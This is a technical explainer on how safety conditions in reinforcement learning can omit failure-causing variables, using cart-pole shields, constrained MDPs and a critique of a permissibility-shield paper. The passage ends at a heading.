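# Incomplete safety specifications in reinforcement learning: safety conditions that omit variables which cause failure

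## How safety conditions are written and enforced in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. Engineers who want to use it on robots, vehicles or industrial plant usually add a safety condition, a rule the agent must follow during and after learning, such as keeping a pole upright or staying near the centre of the lane. The condition is incomplete if it omits a quantity that can cause failure by itself, because the agent can then follow the rule at every step and still fail. Whether the usual safety methods catch this depends on what they take as their starting point.

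### A cart, a pole and an episode

The standard example is a cart on a track with a pole hinged to its top. Gymnasium, a widely used public library of test environments, includes a version called *Cart Pole*. Its state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. At each time step, the agent pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. The simulator then computes the next state and gives a reward of +1.

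A policy is a rule that takes a state and returns an action (or a probability for each action). Learning adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. The states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning.

Each training episode begins with all four numbers at random values between −0.05 and 0.05. It terminates if the pole leans more than 12° from the vertical, or if the cart's centre gets more than 2.4 units from the middle of the track. If neither happens, the simulator truncates the episode at the time limit of 500 steps.

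The designer of a task chooses its termination rule. Gymnasium's *Inverted Pendulum*, another task with a cart and a pole, terminates when the pole's angle passes 0.2 radians (about 11.5°) or when a state value stops being finite. The rule does not limit the cart's position on its track.

### The safety predicate and the failure set

A safety predicate is a yes-or-no condition on the state that the agent must keep true, such as "the pole is within 12° of vertical". Someone on the project writes it as a formula or a few lines of code, normally before training starts.

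The failure set is the set of all states that count as failure in the intended use, whether or not anyone anticipated them or wrote them down. It depends on the system's purpose and surroundings. For example, if hitting the end of a real track breaks the cart, those collisions belong to the failure set. In a benchmark, the termination rule can stand in for the failure set because the designers wrote it out in full, but a working robot seldom comes with such a list.

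The safety predicate and the failure set can differ even in an ordinary experiment. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, Bastani (2019) gave a cart-pole agent the task of driving the cart to the right at a target velocity of 0.1 while keeping the pole's angle within 0.15 radians. This safety predicate depends on only one of the four state variables. It is a fair choice for testing whether a method satisfies a given constraint. The experiment did not need to establish whether the predicate would be sufficient for a cart on a track of finite length, which depends on the failure set.

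The term "failure set" can be misleading, because in some papers it refers to a set defined by the written specification rather than to the failures that actually occur. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) uses it for the histories from which no choice of actions can still satisfy the written formula. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) starts from a failure set that the designer supplies.

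Some safety conditions concern more than one moment. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) use the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. To limit wear, the inflow valve must also stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch. They write such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "at the next step" to ordinary true-or-false logic. A formula is a safety specification if every violation shows up after finitely many steps and nothing later can repair it. The simplest case requires a single condition, such as "the level is below 100", to hold at every step.

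### A cost with a budget

One way to enforce a condition is to charge for breaking it. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark suite, gives the standard definition of a constrained Markov decision process, which it credits to Altman's work of 1999. To the usual ingredients the designer adds a cost function $c(s,a)$ and a threshold $d$. The agent must then maximise expected reward subject to

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d.$$

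For the cart, the cost could be 1 whenever the pole is past 12° and 0 otherwise. In each time step, the agent sees the state and pushes the cart, and the simulator returns the next state, the reward and the cost. Nothing blocks an unsafe push. The cost affects the agent's behavior only later, when the learning algorithm updates the policy. A common method subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward and raises the multiplier while the policy's cost exceeds the budget.

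The constraint limits only the average cost. Suppose the budget is 0.1 per episode without discounting, and each episode ends as soon as the pole drops. A policy that drops the pole in one episode out of ten meets the budget exactly. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also objects that a policy can satisfy the budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions. Its method caps the cost of each action and recomputes the cap from the remaining budget and time. This makes enforcement stricter, but the cap applies to the same function $c$. If $c$ is zero at the end of the track, neither the budget nor the cap restricts going there.

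### A shield computed in advance

A shield is a component that checks the agent's chosen action against a safety specification and replaces the action if the check fails. Alshiekh and colleagues compute their shield before learning begins, using the specification and an abstraction of the environment. The specification is an automaton, a machine that reads the run step by step and enters an error state on a violation. The abstraction is a coarse model of everything the environment might do. In the abstraction for the tank, between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, none flow in while it is closed, and between 0 and 1 flow out.

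The algorithm combines the two into a game between the agent and the environment, which the agent loses if the specification reaches its error state. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, describes how to solve such a game. The method starts with the set of unsafe states and repeatedly adds every state where the environment can respond to any action the agent takes with a move into the set, until the set stops growing. The remaining states form the winning region, and the shield permits an action only if every possible response from the environment leads to a state in that region.

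At one time step, the tank holds 94 litres, the valve has been closed for a while, and the agent proposes to open it. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds. In the worst case, 2 litres per second flow in and none flow out, so the level reaches 94 + 6 = 100 litres, which violates the specification that it stay below 100. The shield therefore substitutes "keep closed", the environment carries out that action, and the agent receives the next state and the reward. At 93 litres, the worst case is 99, so the shield allows the valve to open. This matches the limit of 93 that Alshiekh and colleagues report for their shield. Look-ahead is this use of the dynamics to reject actions that make a later violation unavoidable.

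A post-posed shield acts after the agent has chosen an action, while a preemptive shield acts first and limits the agent to a list of permitted actions. Probabilistic shields tolerate a small risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a software tool that computes the risk of every state-action pair from a generated model and a property such as "the agent reaches lava". The user sets the risk threshold, and one of the demonstrations uses 0.01 and 0.001.

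### A shield that simulates a backup policy

Solving the game in advance requires covering every state, and the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Bastani's model predictive shielding checks only the current state. It needs known, deterministic dynamics and a backup policy, the controller that takes over when the shield rejects the agent's action. In the cart-pole example, the learned policy is meant to move the cart to the right, while the backup policy is meant only to steady the pole.

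Suppose the learned policy proposes a further acceleration to the right. Before applying it, the shield computes the state $x'$ that would result, then simulates the backup policy from $x'$ for up to $N$ steps, with $N = 100$ in Bastani's test. If the simulated cart reaches an invariant state (one from which the backup policy stays safe for ever) within those steps and without first leaving the safe set, $x'$ is recoverable and the real cart accelerates. Otherwise, the backup policy acts for this time step, and the learned policy can propose an action again at the next.

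A short induction proves that this works. The cart starts in a recoverable state, and from any recoverable state, both an accepted action and the backup policy lead to a recoverable state. All recoverable states lie in the safe set, so the cart never leaves it. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later improved the intervention by having a planner choose a replacement action that also makes progress on the task, but it uses the same test to trigger a replacement.

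### What the guarantee covers

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded run can reach the specification's error state only after the abstraction has reached its own error state, which happens only when the environment does something the model ruled out. Bastani proves that every run from a permitted starting state stays in the given safe set if the dynamics match the simulator's. In both cases, the agent is guaranteed never to violate the written specification if the model is right.

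Write $P$ for the set of states that the safety predicate calls safe and $F$ for the failure set. Under its assumptions the theorem delivers

$$s_t \in P \quad \text{for all } t.$$

The person who relies on the system wants $s_t \notin F$ for all $t$. A guarantee that $s_t \in P$ for all $t$ ensures this only if $P \cap F = \emptyset$, meaning that no failure state satisfies the safety predicate. Neither theorem assumes or proves this condition, because $F$ is not an input to either construction. Alshiekh and colleagues define safe reinforcement learning as learning an optimal policy while satisfying a temporal-logic safety specification, so in their usage "safe" means that the system satisfies the written specification.

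I don't think the "if the model is right" clause fixes the guarantee, even if a correct model of the cart would include the ends of the track.

Even if a model represents the ends of the track perfectly, a shield whose specification omits them will still let the cart run into them, because the agent loses the game only when the specification reaches its error state. The modeller also has little reason to include them. Alshiekh and colleagues list as an advantage that the computation needed to build a shield does not depend on parts of the state that are irrelevant to enforcing the specification, and *Communications of the ACM*'s overview recommends pruning features irrelevant to safety, such as the temperature around a delivery drone. If the safety condition concerns only the pole's angle, the cart's position is irrelevant to enforcing it because, as Bastani notes, the cart-pole's dynamics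 are the same everywhere on the track. A variable missing from the specification is therefore likely to be missing from the model too.

The overview warns that a shield will not prevent the agent from reaching an unsafe state if the model wrongly treats that state as safe. This warning applies to missing safety conditions as well as wrong dynamics, because the model includes the safety specification by marking certain states as unsafe. The overview gives no method for finding unsafe states that were left unmarked.

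### Shielding in 2026

Recent work has mostly addressed the other half of the condition, the requirement that the model be correct. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that the designer knows the transition probabilities. They sample each state-action pair between 10 and 20,000 times, put a confidence interval around every probability, and build a shield against the worst case within those intervals. If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, every policy the shield admits satisfies the specification with at least the required probability. In tests on media streaming, a gridworld and Pacman, these shields met the required probability, while shields built on point estimates frequently missed it at small and moderate sample sizes.

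The assumption about the model can therefore be weakened considerably, but the temporal-logic formula, the labels that connect states to its terms and the permitted probability of violation must still be supplied. The experiments measure safety as the share of test runs that satisfy the same formula, so a run that ended badly in a way the formula omits would count as a success.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) rely even less on knowledge of the environment in *RECREG*. They consider constrained Markov decision processes often inappropriate where safety is critical, because the constraint holds only in expectation, and they train a backup policy to minimise the probability of a violation. Their method has three modes, which use known transition probabilities, estimate them from counts, or learn the risk of each action directly without a model. All three require the automaton for the safety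 property to be supplied in advance. The main theorem bounds the probability of violating that property by a chosen $\epsilon$, provided the backup policy is safe enough from the starting states, the shield assesses risk correctly, and the risks allowed at the individual steps sum to at most $\epsilon$.

Goodall and Belardinelli trained agents to play the Atari game Seaquest under two safety specifications. In the game, a submarine rescues divers while its oxygen runs down and enemies attack. The first specification requires the submarine to surface only with a diver aboard, never run out of oxygen and never take a hit. The second requires only that it surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Both are legitimate tests of the method, which achieved a low violation rate under each. But a submarine satisfies the second specification even if an enemy sinks it before it picks up a diver,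 so a low violation rate under that specification does not show that the submarine avoids being sunk.

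## What it means for a safety condition to omit a variable

A submarine that satisfies its specification and still sinks has entered the failure set without breaking the safety predicate. To define the fault exactly, write a state as a list of variables, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$. Let $J$ be the set of variables that the predicate depends on, and let $s_J$ be their values in state $s$. Two states with the same $s_J$ always get the same verdict:

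$$s_J = s'_J \;\Rightarrow\; (s \in P \iff s' \in P).$$

The uncovered failures, $U = P \cap F$, are the failure states that the predicate accepts as safe. The predicate is sound if $U$ is empty. A variable outside $J$ is an omitted variable if changing it alone can turn some state outside $F$ into a failure state. Bastani's experiment required the pole to stay within 0.15 radians, so $J$ contains only the angle. On a track with ends, the cart's position would be an omitted variable.

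These definitions don't work if "failure" means only a violated constraint, as it does in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025). $F$ is then everything outside $P$, so $U$ is empty no matter what the predicate omits. Researchers can still use this meaning of failure to compare algorithms on a fixed benchmark, but they can't use it to describe a constraint as incomplete.

### A nine-cell example

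Suppose the pole's angle and the cart's position can each be left, middle or right, and the system fails if either is not in the middle. The designer writes a safety condition that requires only that the angle be in the middle.

| | Position left | Position middle | Position right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Angle left** | failure, rejected | failure, rejected | failure, rejected |
| **Angle middle** | failure, accepted | safe, accepted | failure, accepted |
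| **Angle right** | failure, rejected | failure, rejected | failure, rejected |

Eight of the nine cells are failures. The predicate rejects six of them and accepts the other two, the uncovered failures, in which the pole is upright and the cart is at one end of the track.

The counts come from an invented example, so they are not estimates of how often a real cart would fail. A real cart might never leave the middle cell, or it might drift to the end of the track in every episode.

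### Why a tighter limit does not help

Tightening the existing limit cannot make the cart safe. For any set of variables $J$, a sound predicate over $J$ that accepts at least one state exists only if some value of the $J$-variables is free of failure for every value of the other variables. The variables in the cart's limit have no such value.

The proof is short. Suppose the predicate is sound and accepts a state $s$. Take any other state $s'$ with the same values of the $J$-variables. The predicate cannot tell the two apart, so it accepts $s'$ as well, and because it is sound, $s'$ is not a failure. The value $s_J$ is therefore free of failure whatever the other variables do. The converse also holds: if such a value exists, the predicate "the $J$-variables have exactly this value" is sound and accepts something. The largest sound predicate over $J$ collects all such values:

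$$P^*_J = \{\, s : s' \notin F \text{ for every } s' \text{ with } s'_J = s_J \,\}.$$

In the nine-cell example, an angle of left or right fails at all three positions, and an angle of middle fails at two of them. No angle is safe at every position, so $P^*_J$ is empty and the only sound angle-only predicate rejects every state. The same holds for a real angle in degrees, since even a limit of 1° accepts an upright pole on a cart that has run off its track.

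Tightening a safety condition can make up for an omitted variable when failure depends on that variable in combination with one the condition includes. Suppose a car skids above 60 km/h on a wet road and above 100 km/h on a dry one. A limit of 100 km/h misses some failures, such as skidding at 80 km/h in the rain. A limit of 60 km/h is sound even though it omits the road surface, but it forces slower driving on dry days. Tightening the angle limit doesn't work for the cart, because its position can cause failure at any angle.

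Logicians study a closely related problem called forgetting, which is to work out what remains of a formula after a variable is removed from the vocabulary. Doherty and Szałas (2023), in *Dual Forgetting Operators in the Context of Weakest Sufficient and Strongest Necessary Conditions*, consider a plant that must keep either its temperature or its pressure low, but whose temperature sensor breaks. The standard operator takes the formula with "low temperature" set to true and again with it set to false, and joins the two versions with "or". The result is always true, so it places no requirement on the plant. Their new operator, weak forgetting, joins the two versions with "and". This leaves "low pressure", which satisfies the original requirement at any temperature.

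The cart's requirement is "angle in the middle and position in the middle". Forgetting the position in the standard way gives "angle in the middle", which is the angle-only predicate. A designer who deletes the position clause from the correct condition gets the same result, which is necessary for safety but not sufficient. Weak forgetting gives a formula that is always false, since no angle is enough by itself to make a state safe.

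The projection result assumes that every combination of values can occur. *Variable Forgetting in Reasoning about Knowledge* (2014) credits Lin (2001) with a more flexible definition of a sufficient condition, which includes a background theory that can rule combinations out. If a clamp holds the cart in the middle of the track, the two uncovered cells cannot occur and the angle-only predicate is sufficient. *On Sufficient and Necessary Conditions in Bounded CTL* (2020) extends forgetting to temporal logic and uses it to compute sufficient conditions for a system to meet its specification. This computation can be slow. The paper finds that model checking for forgetting is NP-complete even in a restricted fragment of the logic, so no known method is fast in every case.

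The same requirement appears when a learning algorithm compresses its state space. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning* (2023) groups concrete states into abstract states, and requires every unsafe state explored so far to be in a group labelled unsafe. If the algorithm grouped the nine cells by angle, each of the three groups would contain a failure, so all three would need the unsafe label. This rule prevents compression from hiding known failures, but it cannot identify failures missing from the original labels.

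### Missing look-ahead

A system can also fail when the predicate covers the whole failure set. Suppose the predicate sets correct limits on both angle and position. A cart is moving right at 1 unit per second, and its brakes can slow it by at most 1 unit per second each second, so it needs $v^2/2a = 0.5$ units to stop. At position 2.0 the cart is within the limit of 2.4, but it cannot stop before 2.5.

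The predicate is sound here, but the controller misuses it by checking only the cart's position and ignoring its speed. Look-ahead fixes this, either by solving a game in advance or by simulating a backup policy. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) includes look-ahead in its definition of a shield.

Speed matters in this case only because it changes the position later. Simão, Jansen and Spaan (2021), in *AlwaysSafe*, give a procedure for finding such indirect influences. It starts with the variables that the cost function depends on, adds every variable that influences them at the next time step, and repeats until there are none left to add. They prove that if two states have the same values for all of these variables, each action has the same cost in both states and gives the same probabilities for the variables' next values. A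 safety calculation can therefore ignore all other variables. For a robot arm that might overheat, it could be enough to track how often the motor ran in the last hour and ignore the arm's target.

In the standard frictionless cart-pole equations, if the cost depends only on the angle, the procedure keeps the angle and angular velocity and discards the cart's position and velocity, but it keeps all four variables if the cost also depends on position. The procedure thus finds the velocities needed for look-ahead, but it takes the cost function as given. Simão and colleagues assume that someone who thoroughly understands the safety issues has supplied the compact model.

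A monitor that checks only the safety condition can miss failures caused by a variable the condition omits. If the condition includes the cart's position, the monitor records a violation when the cart brakes too late and crosses the position limit of 2.4. If the condition covers only the pole's angle, the cart can run off the track with its pole upright and no violation will appear in the log.

### A variable the agent cannot observe

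Sometimes the specification includes the right variable but the agent cannot measure it reliably. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, test a rover that must cross a grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of battery. The rover receives only noisy information about its position and charge.

The method tracks the set of states compatible with everything the agent has done and observed. After each action, it computes which states could follow and discards those that the new observation rules out. The shield permits an action only if, for every observation that could come next, the remaining set still allows a policy that meets the specification with probability one. In a pursuit task, the shield at one point blocked two of the agent's moves because the pursuer could be in too many places. The agent instead scanned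 the grid, which can shrink the set of possible states.

Carr and colleagues trained agents for 5,000 episodes on six tasks using REINFORCE, a basic learning algorithm. Unshielded agents averaged 3,153 violations during learning and 1,023 afterwards, with at most one per episode. Shielded agents had none. Shielding guarantees safety only if its model includes every transition that can happen, but the model does not need the transition probabilities.

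They also gave some agents the set of possible states but no shield. This often helped the agents learn faster, but it could not guarantee safety, because an estimate of the current state does not predict where an action will lead. Estimating a hidden variable therefore does not replace look-ahead, and their shield does both.

Neither part adds a condition that the specification omits. If a specification consisted only of states to avoid and omitted the empty battery, the method could track the charge and still let it run to zero. The specifications that Carr and colleagues use also require the agent to reach a goal. That requirement would indirectly cover this omission if an empty battery stops the rover, but it would not cover damage that leaves the rover able to drive.

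### A variable nobody records

Accumulated cost is a different case because the agent could observe it if it were added to the state. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers et al., 2022) describes a robot with two routes through a hazardous area, where each unit of time adds to a safety cost. Both routes stay within the safety budget, and they cross at one point.

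Suppose a robot has a budget of 10 units. The first route uses 8 units before the crossing and 1 after it, while the second uses 1 before and 8 after. Either route uses 9 in total, but a robot that arrives by the first and leaves by the second uses 16. The robot's position at the crossing is the same on both routes, so a policy that depends only on position behaves the same way there whether the robot has 2 units left or 9.

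The solution is to add the remaining budget to the state. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, define it as

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - l(s_t, a_t)}{\gamma_l}, \qquad z_0 = d,$$

where $l$ is the safety cost of the current step, $\gamma_l$ is a discount factor and $d$ is the initial budget. Without discounting, each step simply subtracts its cost. The method imposes a large penalty whenever $z$ is negative, and Sootla and colleagues prove that the resulting problem has an optimal policy that depends on the original state and $z$ together. "The budget has run out" becomes an ordinary condition on the enlarged state, so a safety predicate can include it.

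How much including $z$ helps depends on the task. In the *Sauté RL* experiments on a double pendulum with a budget of 40, removing $z$ made the agent overcautious. It left much of its budget unused and did considerably worse at the task. On a single-pendulum task, removing $z$ did little harm, because every test run started from nearly the same position and had used similar amounts of the budget by each time step. Sootla and colleagues warn that such a test can easily hide how important the extra variable is.

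The results in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* are more striking, but the comparison is less controlled. A standard algorithm that penalises the average cost had trouble converging on the pendulum task, and adding $z$ almost eliminated violations of the average constraint. Both versions used the same default settings and three random seeds, and according to the paper, tuning could improve the version without $z$. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) applies the technique to tasks that have no final step.

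Recording the budget does not fix a cost function that is zero at the end of the track, because a cart can still go there without using any of the budget.

### A wrong threshold on a named variable

A predicate can name the right variable but set the wrong limit for it. Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020) tested this on a modified cart-pole in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks*. They removed the termination rule, let the cart move anywhere and capped its speed at 1. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each step in which the cart was within its usual limit of 2.4 units and the pole was within its usual limit of 12°.

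Jiang and colleagues compared three versions of one learning algorithm. The baseline had no advice about position. The second used a shield, which predicted the cart's next position from its current speed and blocked a push towards that position if it lay outside a given range. The third used reward shaping, which adds a bonus or penalty during learning to steer the agent towards the range. These bonuses and penalties largely cancel over a long run, and they prove that the learner can recover the best policy for the original reward even if the advice is wrong.

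In one experiment, the shield and the shaping used the true range, −2.4 to 2.4. In the other, they used −2 to 2, which excludes a sixth of the true range. The baseline failed to keep the cart in the scoring range in most trials. Shielding and shaping both improved learning substantially with either range. But with the inaccurate range, shielding restricted the agent too much and earned a lower average reward than shaping.

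This experiment tests only a range that is too narrow, which lowers reward but creates no uncovered failures. A range of −3 to 3 would have created some, because a cart at 2.7 would satisfy the predicate while being outside the true limits. Jiang and colleagues did not test a range that is too wide, so their results provide little evidence about this dangerous kind of error.

The cart-pole specification also omits the pole's angle. A cart at the centre of the track satisfies it even if the pole has fallen over, and correcting the cart's position limit from 2 to 2.4 does not change this. The omission was reasonable in the experiment because the specification was advice to speed up learning, and the agent still learned to balance the pole from the reward. If the reward had also omitted the angle, neither shaping nor shielding with this specification would have protected against the pole falling.

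To distinguish a wrong threshold from an omitted variable, one can take a failure that the safety condition doesn't cover, hold the variables it names fixed, and vary the others. If the state remains a failure for every value of the others, the threshold is wrong. For example, a cart at position 2.7 fails at every pole angle, so the position limit must change. If some values make the state safe, the failure involves an omitted variable. For example, a centred cart with a fallen pole becomes safe once the pole is upright. This test follows from the definitions and needs no experiment, but it requires knowing which nearby states are failures.

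### Matching the repair to the fault

The table assumes that a monitor can evaluate the predicate on the true state, including any part that the agent cannot observe.

| Fault | Predicate at the moment of failure | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted variable | Satisfied | Add a condition on the variable, or tighten an existing limit if failure needs both variables to go wrong |
| Missing look-ahead | Violated | Use the dynamics to reject actions that make failure unavoidable |
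| Variable the agent cannot observe | Violated | Estimate it from past observations and actions |
| Variable nobody records | Violated | Add it to the state |
| Threshold too loose | Satisfied | Tighten the threshold |
| Threshold too tight | No failure, but lost reward | Loosen the threshold, or use shaping where violations are tolerable |

Specifications can be repaired automatically, but the usual warning signs do not reveal omitted variables. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repairs a temporal-logic specification while the agent is running and builds a new shield from the result. The paper discusses how hard it is to diagnose a specification that no controller can satisfy, or a shield that prevents the agent from completing its task. Omitting a variable causes neither problem, because it makes the specification easier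 to satisfy and the shield less likely to intervene. A designer who watches only for blocked tasks will therefore see no sign of the omission.

Faults can also occur together, and repairing one omission often exposes another. Once the designer adds a position limit to an angle-only predicate, the cart's speed matters too, because the shield must leave room to brake. The safety model grows from two variables to four. Braking also tilts the pole, so the shield must find pushes that keep both angle and position within their limits.

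## CartPole with a safety condition on the pole angle alone

In *Safety Through Permissibility*, Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) compared three shields on the cart-pole under a safety rule that omits the cart's position. Two of the shields did badly, and the researchers partly attribute this to the omission. This is the clearest published case of an incomplete safety specification, but the evidence that the omission caused the poor results is weaker than the paper suggests.

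The task came from OpenAI Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium. Its episodes last at most 200 steps of 0.02 seconds, or 4 seconds, but it has the same failure limits of 12° of tilt and 2.4 m from the centre of the track. The safety rule covers only the pole's angle and angular velocity, so it omits one of the two variables that define failure, the cart's position.

### How the cart leaves the track with its pole upright

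A pole leaning to the right will fall unless the cart accelerates to the right. At one specific acceleration, the pole's lean stays constant while the cart keeps speeding up. The calculation below was done for this report from the simulator's equations and is not a published result.

Facebook's *Source code for mtenv.envs.control.cartpole* contains the standard equations. Let $\theta$ be the pole's tilt, $\omega$ its angular velocity, $F$ the push on the cart, $m$ the pole's mass, $\ell$ half its length and $M$ the total mass. The code first computes $u = (F + m\ell\omega^2\sin\theta)/M$, and then the pole's angular acceleration and the cart's acceleration:

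$$\dot\omega = \frac{g\sin\theta - u\cos\theta}{\ell\left(\tfrac{4}{3} - \tfrac{m}{M}\cos^2\theta\right)}, \qquad \ddot{x} = u - \frac{m\ell}{M}\,\dot\omega\cos\theta.$$

If the tilt is constant, $\dot\omega = 0$. The first equation then gives $u = g\tan\theta$, and the second gives

$$\ddot{x} = g\tan\theta.$$

With $g = 9.8$ m/s² and a tilt of 3°, the cart accelerates at about 0.51 m/s². Starting from rest at the centre, it covers 2.4 m in $\sqrt{2 \times 2.4/0.51} \approx 3.1$ seconds, or about 153 steps. It crosses the edge at roughly 1.6 m/s with 47 steps of the episode left, and the pole's tilt has never exceeded a quarter of its 12° limit.

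The simulator allows only pushes of 10 N to the left or right, so the agent cannot apply the steady 0.57 N that this requires. It can approximate that force by alternating between the two, with about 81 pushes to the right and 72 to the left over the 153 steps. Each push changes the pole's angular velocity by about 0.29 radians per second, so the pole wobbles by a fraction of a degree around its average tilt.

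This proves that a condition on the pole angle alone does not cover every failure on this track, and that the agent can reach an uncovered failure well within an episode. It does not show how often a trained agent drifts this way. An agent that leans the pole left as often as right can stay near the centre.

### A rule that lists forbidden actions

The method that Politowicz and colleagues propose builds on permissibility, an idea that Mazumder and others introduced in 2018 to speed up learning. An action is non-permissible in a given state if it cannot lead to the best possible return. A learner that never tries such actions wastes less time. Politowicz and colleagues add unsafe actions to the list:

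$$A_{unp}(s) = A_{\text{unsafe}}(s) \cup A_{np}(s),$$

where $A_{np}(s)$ contains the non-permissible actions in state $s$. Their shield checks whether the agent's chosen action is in $A_{unp}(s)$ and, if so, uses a backup policy instead. It needs no model of the dynamics, because it looks up the current state and action without predicting the next state.

Unsafe actions are treated as non-permissible on the assumption that every unsafe action ends the episode and earns the lowest possible reward. An optimal policy cannot include such an action if a better one is available.

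In CartPole, an unsafe action is defined as moving the cart away from the direction in which the pole is tipping when the tilt exceeds 3° and the pole is still moving outward. Since there are only two actions, the backup policy is to take the other one.

The hand-set gap between 3° and 12° is a form of look-ahead because it gives the agent room to recover, but it isn't always enough. Under the simulator's equations, if the pole passes 3° while rotating outward faster than about 2 radians per second, even constant corrective pushes cannot stop it before 12°.

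The rule does not protect against sideways drift. At a steady tilt of 2.5°, the cart would leave the track after about 167 steps without the shield rejecting any pushes.

### The printed rule has its signs reversed

The paper also states the rule as a formula, which forbids pushing the cart left when $\theta < -3^\circ$ and $\dot\theta < 0$, and right when $\theta > 3^\circ$ and $\dot\theta > 0$. Under Gym's sign convention, these are the pushes that would keep the pole from falling.

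In the simulator's equations, a push to the right makes $F$ positive, which lowers $\dot\omega$ and so reduces a positive tilt. A positive angle therefore means the pole leans right, and the agent corrects it by pushing right. For a pole at −3°, leaning left, a push to the left gives an angular acceleration of about +13.8 radians per second squared, back towards vertical. A push to the right gives about −15.4, which speeds up the fall.

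If the code followed the printed formula with Gym's signs, the shield would reject the push to the left and substitute one to the right. That push would increase the outward speed, so the rule would apply again at the next step. From rest at 3°, the pole would reach 12° in about eight steps, and the agent could not prevent it.

The prose describes the opposite rule to the formula, and the prose rule makes physical sense. The formula may be a misprint, or the code may measure the angle in the opposite direction. The signs in the paper's driving task match its prose, so an error in the CartPole formula is more likely than a misunderstanding of the method. The training results can't be used to tell which version ran, because an agent could get the maximum score under either rule by keeping the pole within 3°. The prose version is the better one to implement when repeating the experiment.

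### Three shields and an unshielded learner

All the agents used a double deep Q-network (DDQN), which trains a neural network to estimate the future reward from each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Politowicz and colleagues trained one version without a shield and three with different shields, and ran each version five times with different random seeds.

| Method | How it rejects an action | CartPole result | Explanation in the paper |
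|---|---|---|---|
| Permissibility shield | Looks the action up in the list | Reached the best performance in 200 episodes | The learner credits rewards to actions that the shield has already processed |
| Pre-computation shield | Solves a safety game in advance | Did better at first, then fell behind | The safety definition omits position, and the learner credits rewards to the wrong action |
| Model-based shield | Simulates future states | Learned more slowly and reached a worse policy | The safety specification is not comprehensive |
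| No shield | Rejects nothing | Had not converged after 500 episodes | The learner took unsafe actions that ended episodes early |

The pre-computation shield follows the method of Alshiekh and colleagues. The model-based shield follows *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021), whose method simulates a limited number of steps ahead.

The permissibility shield learned much faster, and its results varied less between runs. But Politowicz and colleagues stopped plotting each method at its maximum performance, reasoning that many users only want the best policy and do not care if further training makes it unstable. "Converged in 200 episodes" therefore means that the agent reached the top score by then, and the plot does not show whether it stayed there. They also took their training settings from earlier work without searching for better ones, so the settings may have suited some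 methods better than others.

### Did the missing position cause the poor results?

All three shields used a safety definition that omits the cart's position. The permissibility shield still did well, so the omission alone cannot explain why the other two did worse. It could matter in combination with another factor, such as how each learner uses the shield's corrections. Separating these effects would take further runs, since no run added position to the specification.

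The test run of the pre-computation shield suggests that omitting the cart's position from the safety condition did not cause the failure. If it had, the pole should have stayed up while the cart ran off the track, but Politowicz and colleagues describe a pole that quickly became unstable and fell. A correctly computed shield for the pole's angle would have prevented this even with no information about the cart. The shield may have enforced the wrong condition, perhaps because of the reversed signs, or it may have been switched off for the test.

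#### Which action gets the reward

Politowicz and colleagues give a second reason for the pre-computation shield's poor result. Suppose the pole is leaning right at 4° and moving outward, and the agent proposes a push to the left. The shield substitutes a push to the right, the pole stays up, and the agent receives a reward of 1. They say the pre-computation shield credits this reward to the push to the left, which was never carried out, while their method credits it to the push to the right.

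That differs from the method they cite, in which Alshiekh and colleagues always update the executed action with its reward and either punish the rejected action or give it the same reward. Under either option, the shield must stay on after training because the final policy may still propose unsafe actions. A learner that has received credit only for its rejected proposals is even more likely to need the shield. If Politowicz and colleagues tested it without one, it could easily have dropped the pole.

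Later work gives mixed support to the idea that crediting the proposed action harms learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that the critic, the part of a learner that estimates future reward, learn from the executed action and not only the proposed one. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared the two options using five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. On a simulated quadrotor, when a shield replaced unsafe actions with randomly chosen safe ones, crediting the executed action lowered performance on average. The effect was strongest for PPO, an algorithm that assumes its training data come from its current policy. Crediting the proposed action and adding a penalty worked best.

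DDQN does not depend on that assumption, so the result for the closely related DQN is more relevant. On a pendulum task, DQN ended with a mean reward of about −0.07 whichever action received the credit. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* also cites Gros and others (2020), who found that Q-learning needs no correction when the proposed action gets the credit. As long as the shield stays on, proposing a blocked action results in the safe action, so the learner can correctly estimate the value of proposing it.

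The pendulum has no cart or track, so this result cannot show what happens when a shield omits position. But it does suggest that crediting the proposed action would not by itself make a shielded Q-learner fail on a simple balancing task.

#### An angle-only shield that worked

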